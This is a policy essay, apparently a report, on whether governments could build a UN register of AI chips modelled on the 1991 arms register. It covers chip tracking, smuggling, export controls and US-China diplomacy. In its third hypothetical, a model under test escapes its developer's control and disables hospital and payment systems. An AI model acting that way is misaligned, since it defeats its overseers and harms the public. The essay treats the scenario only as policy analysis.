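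In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft international agreement. It would require countries to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities, where an international body could monitor it. The agreement would create a register of holdings with inspections, and would demand far more of states than anything the General Assembly considered in 1991.

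American officials have shown more interest in checking where individual chips are. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) discusses a study of such methods by three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In one method, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. A chip that does not reply could be in a smuggler's warehouse or switched off. Even a prompt reply does not show who is using the chip.

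Malaysia could become a small test of a national AI chip registry. If the United States supplies a list of Nvidia AI chip importers, Malaysia could track shipments in a public registry and check that the chips stay in the country, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). No government appears to have proposed a worldwide registry at the UN.

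### Are chips harder to count than tanks?

Chips are easier to count at the factory. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. All but Huawei rely mainly on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. If these companies reported their output, a registry of AI chips would start with better figures than the UN Register has ever had for tanks.

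Reporting imports would also be less one-sided than it was for the arms importers of 1991. American companies design most AI chips but have most of them made abroad, so import figures would show much of what the United States acquires. They would not include the chips Huawei makes in China, but that omission is small for now, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

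The Register's definition of a transfer would not work for AI chips, however, because most of them pass between companies, not states. A government can report its tanks by counting its own property, but to report AI chips it would have to collect figures from companies that may consider those figures trade secrets. It would also have to decide whether to include chips used to recommend videos or rank advertisements, since the same hardware can often train a model with military uses.

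Chip counts are also less informative than tank counts. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled. A register could instead measure computing power in H100-equivalents, but any single measure favours some chips over others. By Epoch's estimate, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on how quickly chips communicate, grew 4.6-fold. The 1992 panel similarly argued over whether to count a light trainer the same as a modern fighter.

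New chips also replace old ones quickly. By January 2026 the H100 accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, though chips already in use could keep running. At the growth rate since 2022, an accurate total for one December would cover only about 30 per cent of the stock a year later. The Register's returns are now due five months after the end of the year they cover. That delay matters little for tanks, which armies keep for decades, but a total for AI chips would be badly out of date by the time anyone read it.

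A developer can rent chips on another continent and start using them the same day, without any hardware crossing a border. This has no close equivalent among tanks, since a country using another's tanks has to bring them to the battlefield or fight where they already are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that the location of a system does not necessarily show who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very few of the chips they use. A country could truthfully report no new chips for a year in which its companies doubled the computing power they rented abroad.

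## Could a comparable shock lead states to report AI chips?

After a shock involving AI, governments might report how many chips they have, as they now report arms transfers to the Register. They might also refuse to sell chips to certain buyers, warn each other about accidents and attacks, or regulate AI models. In 1991 governments blamed Iraq's imported weapons for the invasion of Kuwait, so counting arms imports was a fairly natural response. AI chips do harm only through the software that runs on them, so people might blame the software instead.

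Three imaginary events show how much depends on where the chips came from and what someone did with them.

### An attack using imported chips

Suppose a government legally buys 200,000 AI chips abroad over four years. It trains a model on them that can break into computer networks, then uses the model to shut down a neighbour's electricity supply for two weeks.

This event comes closest to Iraq's case. The attacker would have built up its capacity through years of approved purchases, and its neighbour would want to know who had sold it the chips. But no single supplier could have stopped Iraq from arming, whereas the United States can restrict the sale of most AI chips because they are American designs. An embarrassed American government could tighten its export licences at once, without waiting for a UN agreement.

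Governments would blame the stock of chips only if the attack had required a large one. But an attacker could download a model that a company had trained and released, and run the attack on 500 rented chips. If those chips were in a country that held 100,000, the country's return would not have looked unusual. Governments would probably blame the attackers and the company that released the model, and would consider restricting such releases.

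American officials already tend to treat AI-assisted attacks as a problem of models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, and that he thought the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that a month earlier the US government had ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies. Neither response requires counting chips, but a two-week blackout would put governments under much more pressure, and they might then count chips as well.

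### A hidden data centre full of smuggled chips

Suppose journalists find a data centre holding 100,000 smuggled chips in a country thought to have almost none. Governments would worry about the hardware itself, because they might not know what anyone had used it for.

The nearest real case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *The powerful figures caught up in the Nvidia scandal* (Bragg, 2026) reports that the company bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in roughly two years.

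The scandal led to investigations and stricter licensing. Public Trust Tracker's timeline, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), shows that the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The Justice Department had announced no charges by 1 December. Congress and Nvidia's board are also investigating. In mid-November the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), although the bureau administers export controls.

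These measures all rely on American law, and none provides for other governments to declare their chips. In September 2025, Singapore asked the United States for help with its own Megaspeed investigation, and it later complained of receiving "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. Malaysia's trade minister made a similar complaint in December 2026. Both governments wanted to know about particular companies, and the United States could give them that information privately, without a register.

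A larger discovery would probably also lead first to tighter export controls. Iraq broke an international promise with its secret uranium plants, which helped to justify more intrusive inspections, but no comparable promise limits how many AI chips a country may have. Smuggling them breaks American export law, but China does not accept that law as a reason to interfere in its trade with other countries. Anyone who declared smuggled chips would also give American prosecutors evidence.

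Even so, a register could help to detect a hidden data centre if it counted chips from the time they left the factory. Suppose chipmakers report selling one million chips, while governments declare 870,000 in use and 30,000 scrapped. Investigators would then know that 100,000 chips were missing, though not where they were. This makes the hidden data centre the most likely of the three events to produce a serious proposal for a register. But the United States might prefer a compulsory system for tracking its own exports, because a voluntary UN register would let the host country choose not to report.

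### An accident at a leading company

In the third event, an American company loses control of a model it is testing on chips bought in the United States. The model disables hospital and payment systems in several countries before engineers can stop it.

Most people would blame the company, and perhaps the American government for supervising it badly. Other governments would want a prompt warning and an explanation, as they did after Chernobyl. They would have less reason to ask how many chips the United States owned, and would probably demand incident reporting and stricter testing of models. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission.

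Chips would become more important if investigators concluded that the model was dangerous because of the computing power used to train it. Governments might then limit the largest training runs, and to enforce the limit they would need to know where the biggest clusters were. In 1991 governments founded a register without agreeing on any limits, but here they would be counting chips to enforce a limit they had already agreed on, which would require inspections as well as voluntary returns.

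| Event | Would people blame accumulated chips? | Who else might take the blame? | Likeliest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack using imported chips | Partly, if the attacker trained its own model | The attacker, chip sellers, the developer of a downloaded model | Tighter export denial, control of models |
| Hidden data centre | Yes | Smugglers, the host country, export officials | Tighter export denial, perhaps tracking of chips |
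| Accident at a leading company | Probably not | The company and its government | Incident reporting, control of models |

### What governments agreed in 2026

In September 2026, after weeks of calls from prominent figures for stricter AI regulation, Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, which include tariff cuts. The seventh item sets up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but the list does not mention chips. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the White House, except that the American version calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

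The incident channel would suit the third imaginary event best, but governments would have to settle many details before it could work like the convention that followed Chernobyl. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts valued the new working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

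Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and not to let AI launch major military operations on its own. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement concerns how armies use AI, so a country could comply fully and still keep its stock of chips secret.

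The American rule on remote access took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that the spying allegations about Huang had not come up between Trump and Xi. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the meeting, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

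The White House also obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in an accord they signed with Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Nvidia and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Standards for internal controls are to follow in January. An auditor might well ask a company how much computing power it has, but none of the tasks Reuters describes involves reporting chips to other governments.

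No disaster on the scale of the hypothetical ones happened in the year this record covers, so it doesn't rule out a chip register after such a shock. Few governments were ready to publish their arms transfers in the spring of 1990 either, but in 1991 a group of experts was already studying how to do so. The United States and China started a way to talk about incidents in 2026, and after a shock it would be easier to expand that than to begin counting chips.

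### Is the UN preparing a study?

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty members are to publish an annual summary of research on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. The Assembly also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting at which governments can discuss the panel's findings.

The AI panel could report that AI chips are concentrated in a few countries, and might recommend better data on them. But the Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters and asked it for reports that are relevant to policy without prescribing it, whereas it had asked the arms experts for ways to promote transparency. The AI panel's narrower mandate would make it hard for it to propose a register meant to warn of military build-ups.

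The arms experts came from governments, so their agreement was some evidence of what governments might accept, whereas the members of the AI panel serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objections of the United States, whose cooperation a chip register would need most.

Researchers outside the UN have described how a chip registry could work, so a UN group could build on their work. They have not settled the diplomatic questions, such as which country should declare a rented chip. If the Assembly commissioned a study on chips in December 2026 and the study took as long as the one on arms transfers, the report would arrive in July 2029. If the world's AI computing power kept growing at its rate since 2022, it would by then be about 22 times as large as in December 2026.

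### Why a register might still be possible

A small group of governments could supply most of the figures. If the governments with authority over the five main chip designers collected the companies' sales figures, they could estimate many countries' imports without those countries' help, much as Brazil's return for 1992 covered imports that Saudi Arabia had not reported. Most of the manufacturing takes place in Taiwan, which is not a UN member, so the organisers would need another way to include its figures.

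Governments could start with existing export licences and data centres' records of their customers. At first, each government might publish only its total computing power once a year, without naming companies or buildings. A small country with ten large data centres could compile its report by writing to each one, if the law required the operators to answer.

The United States may also need declared figures more in future than it does now. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that China can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thought the companies were probably many years behind. But if Chinese factories catch up, American licensing records will cover a smaller share of China's chips, and refusing to sell American chips will matter less.

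Published figures could also correct false fears, which was one of the original purposes of the Register. The highest plausible estimate of China's computing power is almost twice the lowest. If American officials plan for the higher figure when the lower one is true, they may support a larger build-up than necessary. A believable Chinese declaration could prevent that. But China might not want to reveal how little it had, and American officials might suspect it of leaving chips out.

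### Why the largest holders might refuse

If the United States and China refused to take part, even perfect returns from everyone else would cover less than a fifth of the AI computing power added since 2022. Exporters' figures would fill some of the gap, but they would not cover the chips that Huawei makes and sells within China.

In 1991 the Register's main sponsors were countries like Britain, which could publish their arms exports while leaving their stockpiles out of the standard report. For AI chips, the United States is both the obvious sponsor and the largest holder. It would gain some information about China but would have to disclose far more hardware of its own. The European Union, Japan and Canada could sponsor a register without the United States, as Europe and Japan took the lead in 1991, but they have relatively few chips, so they could offer little in exchange for American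 figures.

Rivals can still agree to exchange information. In 1990, NATO and Warsaw Pact countries agreed to tell each other how many tanks they had, but their relations were improving quickly and both sides were accepting ceilings. Neither condition currently holds between China and the United States. Trump's opposition to global AI rules is a less permanent obstacle, since a later president could change it. The United States abstained on the arms study in 1988 but co-sponsored the Register three years later.

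In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to manage chip sales worldwide by issuing the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how much AI computing power many countries could import. To apply the limits, American officials would have had to keep running totals of what each country bought. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration announced in May 2025, amid protests from industry and American partners, that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. The rule threatened to cut off these countries' supplies, so their protests do not show that they would oppose publishing figures. But they would have reason to ask whether a register was preparation for new limits.

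Companies would also object, because the number of chips a company owns helps competitors guess how large a model it can train and how many customers it can serve. Even a national total can reveal a company's count. If two companies own all 90,000 chips in a small country, the one with 50,000 can work out that its competitor has 40,000. The UN could publish broad ranges or wait a few years before releasing the totals, but either would make the figures less useful as a warning.

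These objections seem stronger than the case for a worldwide register of holdings, at least while export denial still works. A voluntary register of exports looks more feasible, because a few governments could begin it without everyone else's consent. But it would miss chips that China makes for its own market and chips that companies rent in other countries.

### Who would repeat the complaint of 1991?

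Under a register of chip transfers, the United States, which imports most of its AI chips, could make the complaint that arms importers made in 1991, while China could leave out the chips it makes for itself. As China's chip industry grew, the United States might demand that the register include national production, a step China declined to support for weapons in 1993.

China currently objects to American export restrictions. After the November rule, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused the United States of overstretching national security and called the restrictions "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, as Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).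 Neither ministry was commenting on a register, but a government that sees American controls as an attempt to hold back its industry would be unlikely to volunteer a list of data centres that could help the United States tighten them.

China has also used the language of fairness at the UN. In 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, including Brazil, China, Egypt, India and Indonesia, called for UN-centred global AI governance that takes account of developing countries' needs. They were asking mainly for a larger role and better access to the technology, which a table of chip totals would not provide.

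Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil have a more specific reason to complain, because the November rule names them, along with Singapore, as places where chips may be diverted. If a Malaysian company and a qualifying American company wanted the same chips for data centres near Kuala Lumpur, the Malaysian company's supplier would need an American licence, while the American company's supplier would only have to report the shipment. If Malaysia were asked to publish figures on its chips for a register, and the United States used them to decide on licences, the Malaysian government could make much the same argument as Cuba did in 1991.

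Malaysia would not necessarily oppose a register. Its trade minister has complained that he has too little information about imported chips, whereas the objectors in 1991 worried about what they would have to reveal. He might support a register that gave his government the names of importers, but one that published only national totals would give him little of the information he wants.

### A possible bargain

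If a shock led to a register of AI chips, governments would probably make it voluntary, like the arms register. They might ask each state for a single annual figure for the total computing power of its data centres above a certain size, excluding military and intelligence sites. They could also invite states to add background information on chips made at home and computing power rented abroad, and promise to review the scope after a few years. Developing countries would probably want the resolution to mention access to computing power, as weapons importers in 1991 got a reference to their right to acquire arms.

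The United States and China would find it harder to agree on how governments could use the figures. The United States collects information about chips mainly to enforce its export controls. China would probably want a guarantee that nobody would use the figures it reported to enforce those controls, and an American government could hardly promise to ignore evidence of smuggling. Governments could leave a similar problem unresolved in 1991 because the Register did not require anyone to stop selling arms, whereas the largest supplier of chips is already refusing sales.

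States could avoid this problem by reporting only national totals, without locations, chip models or serial numbers. China could then declare its computing power without showing which chips had been smuggled. But American officials would still notice if its total was much larger than its legal purchases and known production. China would have to decide whether reassuring them about its true strength was worth giving them a reason to investigate.
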